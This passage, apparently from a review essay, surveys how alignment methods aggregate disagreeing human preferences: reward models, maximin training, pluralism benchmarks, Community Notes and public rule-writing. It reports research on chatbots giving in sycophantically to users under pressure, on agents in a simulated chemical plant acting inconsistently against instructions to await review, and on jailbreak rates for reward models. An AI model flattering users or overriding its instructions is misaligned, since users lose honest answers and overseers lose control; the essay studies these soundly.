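B comes first, even though most raters prefer A to B. As *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes, a Borda count can pass over an option that beats every other option head to head. The minority may welcome that result here, since 40 people rank A last and nobody ranks B last. But the outcome depends on C, which no one wants. If the developers hadn't included C, A would have won 60 to 40. Developers can therefore affect whose preference prevails just by choosing which answers raters compare.

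An answer's Borda count adds up the share of other answers that each rater ranks below it, so it ignores how strongly raters feel. A rater's lowest-ranked answer counts the same whether the rater finds it disastrous or mildly dislikes it. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this isn't always a fault, because a system that catered to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

If hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, then under mild conditions the reward model does rank answers by their average value. The variation is not the same in the Pell Grant example, where opinions about the grant vary far more than opinions about the other answer. The paper also proves that no method can always recover the correct order of average values from comparisons alone, however many comparisons it has.

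Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest a reward model that gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single one. They tested this on a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, with no labels showing which criterion each rater had used. On jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, an ordinary reward model trained on all the data scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. One version of the new model did so 32% of the time when answers were compared by the average of their ranges, but only 13% of the time when they were compared by the bottom 1%. With the bottom 1%, its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

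Judging answers by their worst plausible score gives objectors something close to a veto. That makes sense when they object that an answer would help someone do harm, but less sense if, for example, they were students who found an answer about the Pell Grant slightly boring. A wide range of scores also doesn't show why people differ, because the method treats a rater's random errors the same way as a lasting conflict between raters.

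### How much average welfare can be lost

Siththaranjan and colleagues mostly treat each choice as a definite preference and count any error as part of the hidden context. Real raters are less consistent when they care less, so their inconsistency gives some information about how strong their preferences are. Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang use this in *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) to calculate how badly a trained model can serve people on average.

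They assume that each person's values for the answers lie between 0 and 1, and that each person chooses according to an individual Bradley-Terry formula:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(β × (value of a − value of b))

The number β measures how reliably people choose what they prefer. The distortion of a training method is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value the trained model delivers. A distortion of 1 would be perfect, and a distortion of 5 means people might get only a fifth of the best achievable average value.

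Suppose β is 10. For 10% of people, answer A is worth 1 and B is worth 0. For the other 90%, A is worth 0 and B is worth 0.023. People in the small group almost always choose A. The rest hardly care, so they choose B only about 56% of the time. A wins 49.8% of comparisons, so B narrowly wins. But the average value of A is 0.1 and the average value of B is about 0.021, so choosing B loses almost four-fifths of the possible value.

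The ratio in this example is 4.8, close to half of β. Gölz and his co-authors prove that when β is large, no method that uses only comparisons can guarantee a worst-case distortion below about half of β. A method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves this bound. It looks for a policy (a way of choosing answers, possibly at random) that no other policy beats in more than half of comparisons, rather than scoring answers one at a time. This requires a more complicated training process, in which a model must predict the outcome of comparisons and the policy must match or beat competing policies.

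Standard RLHF does worse, with a worst-case distortion of at least about β, twice the optimum. Developers usually limit how far training can move a chatbot from its starting point. With that limit, the distortion can grow exponentially with β or even be unbounded, depending on which pairs raters compare.

These results complicate the case for removing noise. If the 90% had answered the same question many times and the developers had kept only each person's usual choice, B would have won by 90% to 10%. The only sign that the 90% didn't much care was that their answers varied. Developers should remove noise if they want to know how many people disagree, but keep the repeated answers if they want to know how strongly.

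Distortion also depends on where utility is set to zero, which comparisons can't reveal. Suppose the 90% get an extra 0.5 from both answers. Every comparison stays the same, but the averages become 0.55 for A and 0.47 for B, and the ratio falls to about 1.2. So the data can't show whether choosing B was a disaster or a minor loss. Because the guarantee concerns the average, it also allows a policy that is terrible for a few people, as long as enough others benefit.

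### Training for the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), by Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues, applies maximin to groups of raters instead of averaging their preferences. It first proves that a single reward model can't serve every group well when their preferences differ. The shortfall depends on how far apart the groups are and how little of the data comes from the minority.

The method first sorts raters into groups by what they choose. It starts with a rough division, trains a reward model for each group, moves each rater to the group whose model best predicts that rater's choices, and repeats. It then trains a chatbot to maximize the lowest score that any group gives it:

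objective = the lowest average reward among the groups − a penalty for moving away from the original model

If the groups and their scores are right, no other chatbot under the same penalty could do better by this measure. Chakraborty and colleagues report that the method improved results for minority groups by over 33% without making the majority worse off. They tested it on small models (GPT-2 and one with 7 billion parameters) and with groups whose preferences differed clearly.

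Finding the lowest score requires comparing one group's scores with another's, but raters' choices between answers determine each group's scores only up to an added constant. Suppose the first group gives answer A 2 points and answer B 0, and the second gives A 0 and B 1. The lowest score is 0 for both answers, so they tie. Subtracting 5 from both of the second group's scores makes the lowest scores −5 for A and −4 for B, so B wins. Adding 5 instead makes them 2 and 0, so A wins. All three versions fit the raters' choices equally well.

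The developers therefore have to decide where each group's scale begins. They could set every group's average score for the original chatbot to zero, and then maximize the smallest improvement. This is a reasonable convention, but it treats a group that detested the original chatbot and a group that loved it as starting out equally well off. A group of constant objectors would no longer get special attention for its low scores.

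Maximin training also takes more computing. Shapira, Xiong and Singh explain in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models* that when a rule for combining rewards is not a simple weighted sum, developers have to retrain the model each time they change the rule's settings. They propose breaking the problem into a series of weighted sums, which take less computing to solve. They also suggest training a small portfolio of policies that together come close to the best result under many different rules. The people in charge could then compare actual chatbots before choosing a definition of fairness.

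### Several reward functions at once

Groups are hard to identify. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, point out that people with the same recorded traits can disagree sharply, that preferences change with context, and that small groups may supply too little data. Their method doesn't use groups or require a record of which rater made which choice.

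It trains several reward functions and gives each a weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every two answers, the weighted share of functions that prefer the first equals the share of raters who do. If 70% of raters prefer answer a, functions with 70% of the weight should prefer it too. The method tries to minimize the average of the squared gap between the two shares:

error = the average, over prompts and pairs of answers, of (share of functions − share of raters)²

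A set with one reward function for every rater would match the raters' splits perfectly but would be too large to use. Halpern and colleagues prove that a much smaller set can come close. The number of functions needed is at most proportional to 1 divided by the permitted error, so halving the error doubles this bound, which doesn't depend on the number of raters. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no efficient procedure exists for finding a perfectly calibrated set, even for a single prompt and with exact knowledge of how the raters split on every pair.

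In practice, Halpern and colleagues build the set one function at a time. The first learns to predict how the raters split, and each later one concentrates on the remaining errors. After each addition, they adjust all the weights. They tried this with up to eight functions on four datasets, one of which used computed scores instead of human raters. Two to four functions were enough to beat the best possible single function that always sides with the majority, and adding more than about six helped little.

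That is an easy standard to meet, because when raters split 70–30, a function that always sides with the majority in effect predicts 100%, for a squared error of 0.3² = 0.09. An ordinary reward model gives probabilities and could predict 70% by itself. The advantage of a set is that developers can train a separate chatbot on each function. A service could then show users several answers, let them pick the chatbot that suits them, or choose one at random according to the weights. But developers would have to train each reward function and each chatbot separately, and they would need several raters to judge every comparison. Many existing datasets keep only the majority's choice.

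Matching the splits doesn't guarantee that the functions resemble real people. Suppose raters divide evenly between frank and gentle answers, and also between long and short ones. The raters who prefer frank answers might also prefer long ones, while those who prefer gentle answers prefer short ones, or the reverse. Both populations produce the same splits, so the functions could represent two kinds of people who don't exist. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that the true mix can't be recovered without knowing who made each choice. Similarly, if raters have no opinion and split 50–50 by chance, the method will represent them as two opposing camps.

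The method can also exclude a real minority's views, because it lets designers remove outlier functions. Halpern and colleagues allow this because they worry that a calibrated set might include functions that reward things most people would reject. They call a function an outlier if its rate of disagreement with a randomly chosen rater is too many times the lowest achievable rate. They prove that removing outliers has a limited effect on calibration.

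Suppose 10% of raters always choose the opposite of what the other 90% choose. A function that follows the majority disagrees with a random rater 10% of the time, and one that follows the minority does so 90% of the time. If designers set the limit at five times the lowest rate, or 50%, they must drop the minority's function. The error rises only from 0 to 0.01, although the set no longer represents a group whose disagreement was perfectly stable. Whether this is a loss depends on what the group wanted. The calculation is the same for people who want help poisoning someone as for people who follow an unpopular religion.

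The reward functions only rank answers, so they still can't show that someone rejects all of them. For highly contested questions, Halpern and colleagues say that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than reflecting public opinion. A refusal might also suit some people who object to every answer, but developers would need other evidence that such people exist.

### Keeping every rating

These alternatives change the training objective. Ali and colleagues kept the objective largely the same and changed how they prepared the ratings. They used a chatbot with no safety filter to produce 1,761 answers to prompts about gender. About three people on average rated each answer, and their ratings differed in 85% of cases. This includes differences as small as "agree" versus "strongly agree", so it doesn't mean that people took opposite sides that often.

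The paper reports that men rated answers 18% less toxic than women did, conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages describe odds, so the differences are smaller than they sound. If 30% of women called an answer toxic, 18% lower odds would mean that about 26% of men did. Raters also disagreed a good deal within each group, so you could not tell from someone's gender or politics how they would rate a particular answer.

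To test how much the handling of disagreement matters, the researchers prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways and trained seven small open models on each version. They used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then scored the chatbots' new answers for toxicity from 0 to 1.

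| Ratings used for training | Fall in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| The average rating for each answer | 0.229 |
| The most common rating for each answer | 0.158 |
| One rater's rating for each answer | 0.146 |
| Only ratings on which everyone agreed | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority vote, which uses only the most common rating. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information and that removing it weakens alignment. The first claim is well supported, since the chatbots trained only on unanimous ratings improved least. But those chatbots also had far less training data, and keeping every rating provided more training examples than any other method.

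Averaging worked about as well as keeping every rating, even though it gives only one rating per answer and so doesn't preserve disagreement. This suggests a further explanation for the improvement over majority vote. With three raters and a five-point scale, majority vote does badly because there is often no majority. If three people rate an answer 1, 2 and 5, the average is 2.67, which rounds to 3, but each rating is equally common. The researchers broke such ties at random, which amounts to picking one rater's score, so it isn't surprising that majority vote did hardly better than using a single rater. The experiment is good evidence against using majority vote to summarize a few ratings, but weaker evidence that keeping dissenting views caused the improvement.

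How the researchers combined ratings mattered more than whose ratings they used. With equal amounts of data, chatbots trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. The gap between chatbots trained on every rating and those trained on the majority vote was 0.084.

### What a toxicity score leaves out

These scores don't measure whether the people who disagreed with the majority got a fair result. Suppose a chatbot stops telling a certain kind of joke that 75 people find offensive and 25 enjoy. Its toxicity score falls, and the 25 are worse off. If instead 25 people are offended and 75 are not, dropping the joke helps the minority, but the score may fall by the same amount. It would also fall if the chatbot refused to discuss gender at all.

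GPT-4o-mini assigned the scores, applying one standard to everybody. Two human experts checked 50 answers and agreed with it 85% of the time, but they were not the people whose ratings had trained the chatbots. Chatbots trained on Black participants' ratings scored slightly lower for emotional awareness than those trained on White participants' ratings. Only Black users could settle whether these chatbots really were less aware of users' emotions or whether Black participants valued something that GPT-4o-mini doesn't recognize.

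Training a chatbot on every rating doesn't ensure that its answers reflect every view. Ali and colleagues tested each chatbot with randomness switched off, so it gave one answer to each prompt, even when raters had disagreed. Dissenting ratings could influence that answer, but people who disagreed with it got no alternative.

To test fairness, researchers would have to return to the raters. They could show the raters answers from the old and new chatbots without saying which was which, ask whether each answer was acceptable, and ask again a few weeks later. They could report the results separately for people who had repeatedly disagreed with the majority. If those people accepted 40% of the old answers and 30% of the new ones, lowering the toxicity score would have made the chatbot worse for them. Researchers should also report how many people accepted none of the answers from either chatbot.

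## Public processes and deployed systems

If researchers went back to the raters, they might find that some accept none of a chatbot's answers. The chatbot's developers would then have to decide what it should say to those people. Work on pluralistic alignment offers several ways to serve people who disagree with one another, but these are much less suited to people who reject every answer.

### Three forms of pluralism

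Taylor Sorensen and colleagues describe three forms of pluralism in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024). Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether doctors should be allowed to help terminally ill patients die.

An Overton pluralistic model gives one answer that covers every reasonable view. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of positions that a society treats as open to discussion. An answer about assisted dying, for example, would include the argument from patients' freedom, the religious objection to killing, and the worry that disabled people would feel pressure to die.

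A steerable model answers from whatever perspective someone chooses. It argues against assisted dying if the user asks for a traditional Catholic answer, and probably in favor if the user asks for a libertarian one.

A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as people in some population do. If 60% of a country's people are in favour of a policy, 30% are against it and 10% are unsure, the model's answers should divide the same way over many conversations.

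Now suppose the user thinks machines should not discuss how people die at all. An Overton answer can describe her view alongside the others, but the machine would still be discussing how people die. A steerable model could satisfy her if its developers included silence as a setting, but not if they offered only positions on assisted dying. Under distributional pluralism, if 5% of people share her view, the model should decline to answer 5% of the time, at random. She would get an unwanted answer 95% of the time, and 95% of the refusals would go to people who wanted an answer. If the developers took their percentages from a survey that left out people who refused to respond, the model would never decline.

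### How close current models come

Elinor Poole-Dayan and colleagues measured Overton pluralism in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (2025). They asked 1,209 Americans about eight models' answers to 60 questions. A viewpoint counted as covered if the people who held it felt represented by the answer, which is a harder test than whether the answer mentions the view. The models' average scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.41, where 1 would mean covering every viewpoint.

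On the distributional form, Sorensen and colleagues found that ordinary alignment training could move a model's answers further from the spread of human answers. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) found that models were more accurate at describing a group's spread of opinion than at reproducing it over repeated answers to the same question. A model may therefore estimate correctly that 30% of people object and still hardly ever give their answer. Steering models with prompts also has limits. *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (Miehling and colleagues, 2024) found that many models leaned one way to begin with and were easier to steer in one direction than the other.

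Newer models have a more basic problem, which is that rewording a scenario can change what they do. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, put nine frontier models into three simulated jobs, each with a choice that reasonable people could make either way. In one job, an agent that monitors a chemical plant detects a leak, but its instructions are to wait for legal review. The researchers worded each scenario five ways and raised the stakes in five steps, which at the plant ranged from a contained leak to one that would poison a wildlife reserve and a nearby school. They ran each of the 25 combinations 100 times. With the stakes held fixed, rewording changed how often a model acted by as much as 99 percentage points. That was the largest shift, not a typical one, but no model behaved coherently in all three jobs.

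These results make variety in a model's answers hard to interpret. A model that says yes to half of its users and no to the other half could be reflecting a divided public or reacting to how each user phrased the question. An even split among human raters is ambiguous in the same way. Libert and colleagues also count it against a model if it acts about half the time in identical situations. That makes sense for an agent in a chemical plant, but distributional pluralism requires a model to vary its answers in this way on an opinion question that evenly divides the public.

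### Looking for common ground

Other researchers ask people to work towards an answer together. The Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, is an AI mediator for small groups. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, published in *Science* in 2024. It works in four steps:

1. Each member of the group writes an opinion on a question of public policy.
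2. A language model drafts several statements that might express the group's position.
3. A reward model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule picks the winner from the predicted rankings.
4. The members criticize the winning draft, and the system uses their criticisms to write and choose a revised one.

The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Groups were less divided afterwards, and results were similar in an online citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public. The *Guardian* reported that agreement rose by an average of eight percentage points.

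Many people therefore still disagreed at the end. The researchers found that successful statements included dissenting voices while respecting the majority's position. This helps a dissenter whose objection can be stated in a clause, such as "some of us worry about the cost". She may then endorse the statement as a fair account of the group while still opposing the policy. Someone who dislikes every draft equally has no effect on the vote. She can still explain why in the criticism step, but the machine will then produce another draft.

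Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked the public to write rules for a chatbot. Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth and colleagues report the results in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). About 1,000 Americans proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them using Polis, an online tool that sorts voters into groups with similar opinions. The organizers kept statements that had support across the groups. A simplified version of the score multiplies the groups' levels of agreement:

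consensus score = share of group 1 that agrees × share of group 2 that agrees

A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other scores 0.72, while one with 95% and 40% scores only 0.38. A person who votes against everything hardly affects the order. In a group of 100 people, she multiplies every statement's support by 99/100, because she adds one voter and no agreement. Her votes can only change the result for a statement close to the cut-off.

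Proposals that divided the groups were dropped. Some participants wanted the chatbot to put the common good before individual liberty, others wanted the opposite, and neither rule reached the final list. The chatbot will still get questions that set the two against each other and will answer them on some other basis, so leaving out both rules isn't as neutral as it looks. The model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own rules, on all nine dimensions of a standard test, and the two were equally good at language and mathematics. These results show that public rules need not make a model worse, but the tests didn't measure how the outvoted participants felt about the outcome.

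*Collective alignment: public input on our Model Spec* (2025) reports that OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in different countries to rank possible answers to sensitive questions. It then compared their choices with its existing Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Participants mostly agreed with the Spec. Where they disagreed, OpenAI adopted some changes and held back others, including looser rules on erotica for adults and on political material tailored to particular audiences. Participants could also mark any or all of the answers as unacceptable, but their objections were advisory because OpenAI made the final decision.

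In moral graph elicitation, described by Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), a chatbot comes closest to telling people what they value. It talks with each person about a difficult case, such as what to say to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and drafts a short card describing the value behind the person's advice. The person can correct the card. Participants then see pairs of cards and judge whether someone who moved from one value to the other would have become wiser. Each yes adds an arrow from the first value to the second in a graph, and values with many arrows leading to them count as the wisest for that kind of case.

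The researchers tried this with 500 Americans and three divisive questions. Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value had not ranked highest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked at the top even though no one had named those people as experts.

That leaves roughly 55 people who did not say that they felt well represented. They did not necessarily object throughout, since some may have disliked one card or been unsure. The high approval is still evidence against the idea that most people reject a machine's account of their values when they can help to write it. But it does not prove that the cards were accurate, because people also accept made-up descriptions of themselves and defend answers they never gave. Dissenters also have more at stake with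 the graph, because it records the majority's view that moving away from the dissenters' value makes a person wiser.

### Two kinds of rejection in Community Notes

Community Notes is a fact-checking program on the social network X. Contributors write short notes that add context to posts that might mislead people, and other contributors rate the notes. X uses an explicit formula to accept or reject each note, and shows it to the public only if enough contributors with different points of view rate it as helpful. Meta's *Community Notes* has a similar rule, which requires people who have disagreed in their past ratings to agree that a note is helpful.

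The program began on Twitter, as X was then called, under the name Birdwatch. The team that built it published the formula for predicting a rating, where 1 means "helpful" and 0 means "not helpful" (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*):

predicted rating = general mean + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The general mean reflects how readily people rate notes as helpful overall. The rater term is one person's leniency or severity. The note term is the helpfulness that remains after allowing for everything else, and it decides whether the note appears. The viewpoints are positions on a single scale, which the program works out from the ratings without data on which party anyone votes for. The scale has no natural left or right. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) points out that reversing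 the sign of every viewpoint would change no prediction.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara rate two notes, and the general mean is 0.4. Ann's viewpoint is 0.8 and Ben's is −0.8, and both have a rater term of 0. Cara's viewpoint is 0, and she rates harshly, so her rater term is −0.4. Note P has a note term of 0.4 and a viewpoint of 0. Note Q has a note term of 0 and a viewpoint of 0.5, so it appeals to Ann's side.

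| | Note P | Note Q |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.4 + 0 + 0.4 + 0 = 0.8 | 0.4 + 0 + 0 + 0.4 = 0.8 |
| Ben | 0.4 + 0 + 0.4 + 0 = 0.8 | 0.4 + 0 + 0 − 0.4 = 0 |
| Cara | 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.4 + 0 = 0.4 | 0.4 − 0.4 + 0 + 0 = 0 |

Ben and Cara both have a predicted rating of 0 for note Q, but for different reasons. Ben dislikes its slant, which the viewpoint product accounts for. Cara marks every note down by 0.4, which the rater term accounts for. The model therefore doesn't count either rejection against Q's quality, or Ann's enthusiasm in its favour. If nine raters like Ann and one like Ben rated Q, its average rating would be 0.72, but its note term would still be 0.

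In the 2022 version, a note appeared only if its note term was at least 0.40. A note at −0.08 or below counted as not helpful, and anything in between needed more ratings. P would therefore just qualify and Q would not. The program fits all the numbers by minimizing its prediction errors plus a penalty for large values. The penalty on the rater and note terms was five times the penalty on viewpoints (0.15 against 0.03), so the program attributed as much of the ratings as it could to viewpoint first. A note needs good ratings from people with different viewpoints to earn a high note term.

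### Someone who always votes no

The rater term handles a severe rater like Cara well because she still prefers P to Q. It works less well for someone who marks every note "not helpful". Suppose one such rater, Dan, has rated only P and Q. The formula predicts that a neutral rater would give these two notes 0.6 on average, so Dan's rater term is −0.6 if we ignore the penalties. Goyal and colleagues explain that the program in effect estimates a note's quality by subtracting the general mean, the rater term and the viewpoint product from each rating, then averaging the results. For Dan this leaves 0 − 0.4 + 0.6 = 0.2 for both notes, so he pulls P down from 0.4 and Q up from 0. If nineteen other raters put P at exactly 0.40, Dan's rating lowers it to 0.39 and the note stays hidden.

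A second safeguard usually removes someone like Dan. After a first round of calculation, the 2022 program compared each rater's early ratings with the notes' provisional labels. It dropped anyone who matched fewer than 66% of them, then ran the calculation again. If 60% of the labelled notes that Dan rated were helpful, he would match only 40% and be dropped. If 70% were unhelpful, he would match 70% and stay in, even though he had not judged any of them. This filter and a check on people's own notes together removed about half of all raters and ratings. According to Community Notes' *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025), the main model still filters raters between two rounds, but the models for particular topics do not, because they have too little data.

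Goyal and colleagues propose a subtler remedy. They multiply the note term by a number for each rater, which measures how closely that person's ratings follow the quality of notes:

predicted rating = general mean + rater term + (sensitivity × note term) + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

Dan's ratings fit this formula perfectly with a rater term of −0.4, a sensitivity of 0 and a viewpoint of 0. A rater's influence on the note term is proportional to sensitivity, so Dan has none. X publishes the program's code and data, so the researchers could test the idea on 45 million ratings of 365,000 notes. On notes with many ratings, their version needed 26 to 40% fewer ratings than the existing one to reach the same accuracy. Because nobody knows a note's true quality, they measured accuracy as closeness to the estimate that many more ratings would give.

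The remedy could also silence thoughtful dissenters. The program learns what counts as quality from all the ratings, so a rater who consistently applies a different standard looks like one who isn't paying attention. Suppose a nurse approves only of notes that link to the original medical study, and most other raters don't care about links. Her standard is stable and sensible, but it has little to do with the viewpoint scale or the shared idea of quality, so her sensitivity would be low. Adding a second viewpoint scale might help. Wojcik and colleagues found that it reduced the prediction error only from 0.076 to 0.073, but an average over all raters can hide a large improvement for a few.

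The formula also cannot register an objection to notes in general. If every contributor became 0.2 harsher towards every note, the general mean would fall by 0.2, the note terms would stay much the same, and X would publish the same notes. Dan may reasonably think that a social network should not correct its users, but no rating he could give would express that. The system does protect him in another way, because it shows a note only when people with different viewpoints agree. The most divisive posts therefore usually show no note.

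The notes that do appear have fairly broad appeal. In an April 2022 survey of Twitter users, 64% found the selected notes helpful, including nearly 80% of Democrats but only about half of Republicans. In an earlier survey, Wojcik and colleagues compared the formula with a simple rule requiring at least 84% of ratings to be favourable. Notes chosen by the formula did about 3 percentage points better among Democrats and about 10 points better among Republicans. Allowing for viewpoints therefore helped more with Republicans, who were less satisfied, but readers could still disagree about notes that contributors had agreed on.

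Organized rejection is harder to handle. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes* describes how the account Shadow of Ezra asked its more than 160,000 Telegram followers to mark a note as unhelpful. The note had gained "helpful" status about three hours after its author proposed it, and it lost that status about a day after the appeal, though the timing does not prove that the followers caused the change. The investigators found at least twenty similar appeals by this account and another. People who respond to such appeals may rate other notes normally, so their rater terms would not show anything wrong. The program also treats new raters as neutral until it has more data on them, which gives their ratings extra weight as apparent evidence of agreement across viewpoints.

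### Developers' written rules

Chatbots cannot stay silent on every question that divides people, so their developers write rules for answering. In the Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to take an objective point of view by default. They should describe the significant positions fairly, give more weight to those with better evidence, and make the best case for a position when asked. They should still say plainly that some things, such as slavery and genocide, are wrong. OpenAI also tells them not to change their stance just to agree with a user.

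Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. By default, Claude should present several perspectives on questions without a factual or moral consensus, use neutral terms, and keep its opinions on divisive political issues to itself, as most professionals do with the public. Businesses that build on Claude can change some of these defaults, for instance to run a debating tool that argues for one side. In a short passage on pluralism, Anthropic also says it wants Claude to act in ways that people of many traditions could reasonably accept, and to take seriously the perspective of those who would object.

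Both companies thus make the Overton form the default, allow some steering, and rule out certain answers whatever people prefer. Their rules suit a person who rejects one answer better than one who rejects them all. A user who doesn't want to hear about assisted dying can tell the chatbot to stop, and it should normally comply. But her request covers only her own conversation, and neither document gives her a way to object to the chatbot discussing the subject with everybody else, which may be what she minds.

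The phrase about reasonable acceptance again raises the question of who counts as reasonable. The companies decide that themselves, though publishing the rules lets outsiders see and dispute the decision. Written rules also describe only how the companies intend their models to behave, and models that change their behaviour when someone rewords a scenario may not follow a rule about contested values consistently.

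### Does pluralism need a floor?

In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025), Joel Leibo and colleagues argue that much alignment research assumes, without saying so, that rational people who kept talking under ideal conditions would eventually agree on one ethics. They consider this assumption doubtful and unnecessary. They instead treat lasting disagreement as normal and aim to manage conflict rather than end it. They propose that AI systems should fit the context they work in, communities should be able to customize them, the norms should keep adapting, and many overlapping bodies should share authority over them.

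The surveys that followed the same adults for years lend this some support, since most people's attitudes changed little. They don't refute the assumption, because the participants weren't talking under ideal conditions. The proposal also has the practical advantage of not requiring anyone to settle whether moral convergence is possible.

Its weak point is how it treats dissenters inside a community. If a hospital's patients customize their software by majority vote, Cara is outvoted there as she would be in a larger group. A community may also want its assistant to help oppress some of its members. Leibo and his co-authors have a reasonable answer in their fourth principle, because a person who loses in one body can appeal to another or move. A single worldwide standard would have dissenters too, and they would have nowhere else to go. But this answer works only to the extent that people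 can leave. A patient can seldom change hospitals in the middle of treatment, and a child can't choose another family.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, want to settle some questions before consulting any community. They would train AI to be competent, set fixed limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and allow pluralism only within them. In their view, an AI should follow local custom on language, manners and holidays. On real trade-offs, such as growth against conservation, it should present the reasonable views or adapt its advice. It should not help with bribery, even where bribery is normal.

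Kazeev and Phan mainly argue that AI companies would never openly endorse many common values. For example, about 30% of adults worldwide believe that raising a child properly requires physical punishment. A model that matched the world's opinions would sometimes recommend it. They note that leading work on pluralism already excludes some views as unreasonable or hateful, and they want developers to state such limits openly.

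Critics reply that the floor is the product of one culture. Kazeev and Phan accept that any defence of it comes from within a tradition, but they say its parts differ in kind from other values because none of them depends on a poll. They judge accuracy against reality, competence by results, honesty against what the system itself represents as true, and lawfulness by whether officials apply rules predictably. This is their best reply, and it works well for accuracy. If most people in a country believe that a vaccine is dangerous, the number who believe it is not evidence about the vaccine.

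The reply works less well for the examples that motivate the proposal. Parents may lawfully hit their children at home in more than 130 jurisdictions, as the paper notes, and an assistant could advise them on it accurately and honestly, so the only remaining objection is that the advice is incompetent. Kazeev and Phan could argue that it is, citing evidence that physical punishment harms children's development. But they also hold that the user's goal determines which results count, and that choosing between contested goals is a legitimate trade-off. If a parent's goal is obedience, the floor alone does not clearly forbid the advice. To exclude it, developers would also have to commit to the child's welfare, which is a moral value and not an external measurement. A floor may still be necessary, but this one would need more moral content than its supporters admit.

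Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, raise a problem that would remain even if everyone agreed on the floor. Suppose 60% of users favour assisted dying and 40% oppose it, and a chatbot agrees with whatever each user says. Its answers match the 60/40 split, so it passes a test of distributional pluralism, but it never shows any user an opposing view. Researchers call this habit of agreeing sycophancy. Training on people's ratings encourages it because people tend to rate agreement highly.

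To look for it, the researchers wrote 198 short conversations in which a user makes a claim that involves a disputed value, then insists on it more strongly without giving a new reason. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user's position 73% of the time. Outside annotators judged that only 18% of its changes of position rested on a reason, and that in 49% the model simply gave in. GPT-4o, tested on 100 of the conversations, moved towards the user 81% of the time. Neither model is current, and the constitution and the present Model Spec are newer than both models, so the figures don't show whether the companies' rules on contested values work.

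In a third of the conversations, the user's original claim was broadly correct, so moving towards it was not always a mistake. The annotators also had to count unclear cases as giving in, which may inflate the reported rate of giving in. Vishwarupe and colleagues score each reply under pressure from 0 to 1 by multiplying three marks: one for acknowledging that the view expressed is only one among several, one for pointing out the conflict between views, and one for changing position only for good reasons. Claude's average score was 0.21, but its replies under pressure earned the first mark only 11.6% of the time, so the average can't be higher than 0.116 unless it leaves out some conversations. The separate counts are therefore better evidence than the combined score.

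It matters whether a user asked a model to adapt to her, even if adapting to users is what steerable models are for, as their supporters could argue. Someone who requests the libertarian case knows that she is getting one side, but someone who states an opinion and hears it back may mistake the repetition for independent support. The problem also affects anyone who rejects descriptions of her own values. Each time a patient tells an agreeable chatbot that its account of her values is wrong, it will apologize and offer another. When she stops objecting, the hospital cannot tell whether the chatbot has understood her or she has given up.

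A rule against giving in requires someone to judge which reasons are good. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest reporting a range of scores from judges with different standards, stating whose standard applies, or choosing judges who reflect the people who will use the system. Each suggestion applies one of the three forms of pluralism to the judges, so each has the same trouble with a judge who rejects every standard. Users' wishes matter too. Someone who has heard the opposing arguments many times may not want to hear them again from a machine. An assistant can respect both concerns by mentioning once that other people see the matter differently, keeping its own assessment unless it hears a new reason, and dropping the subject when the user asks.
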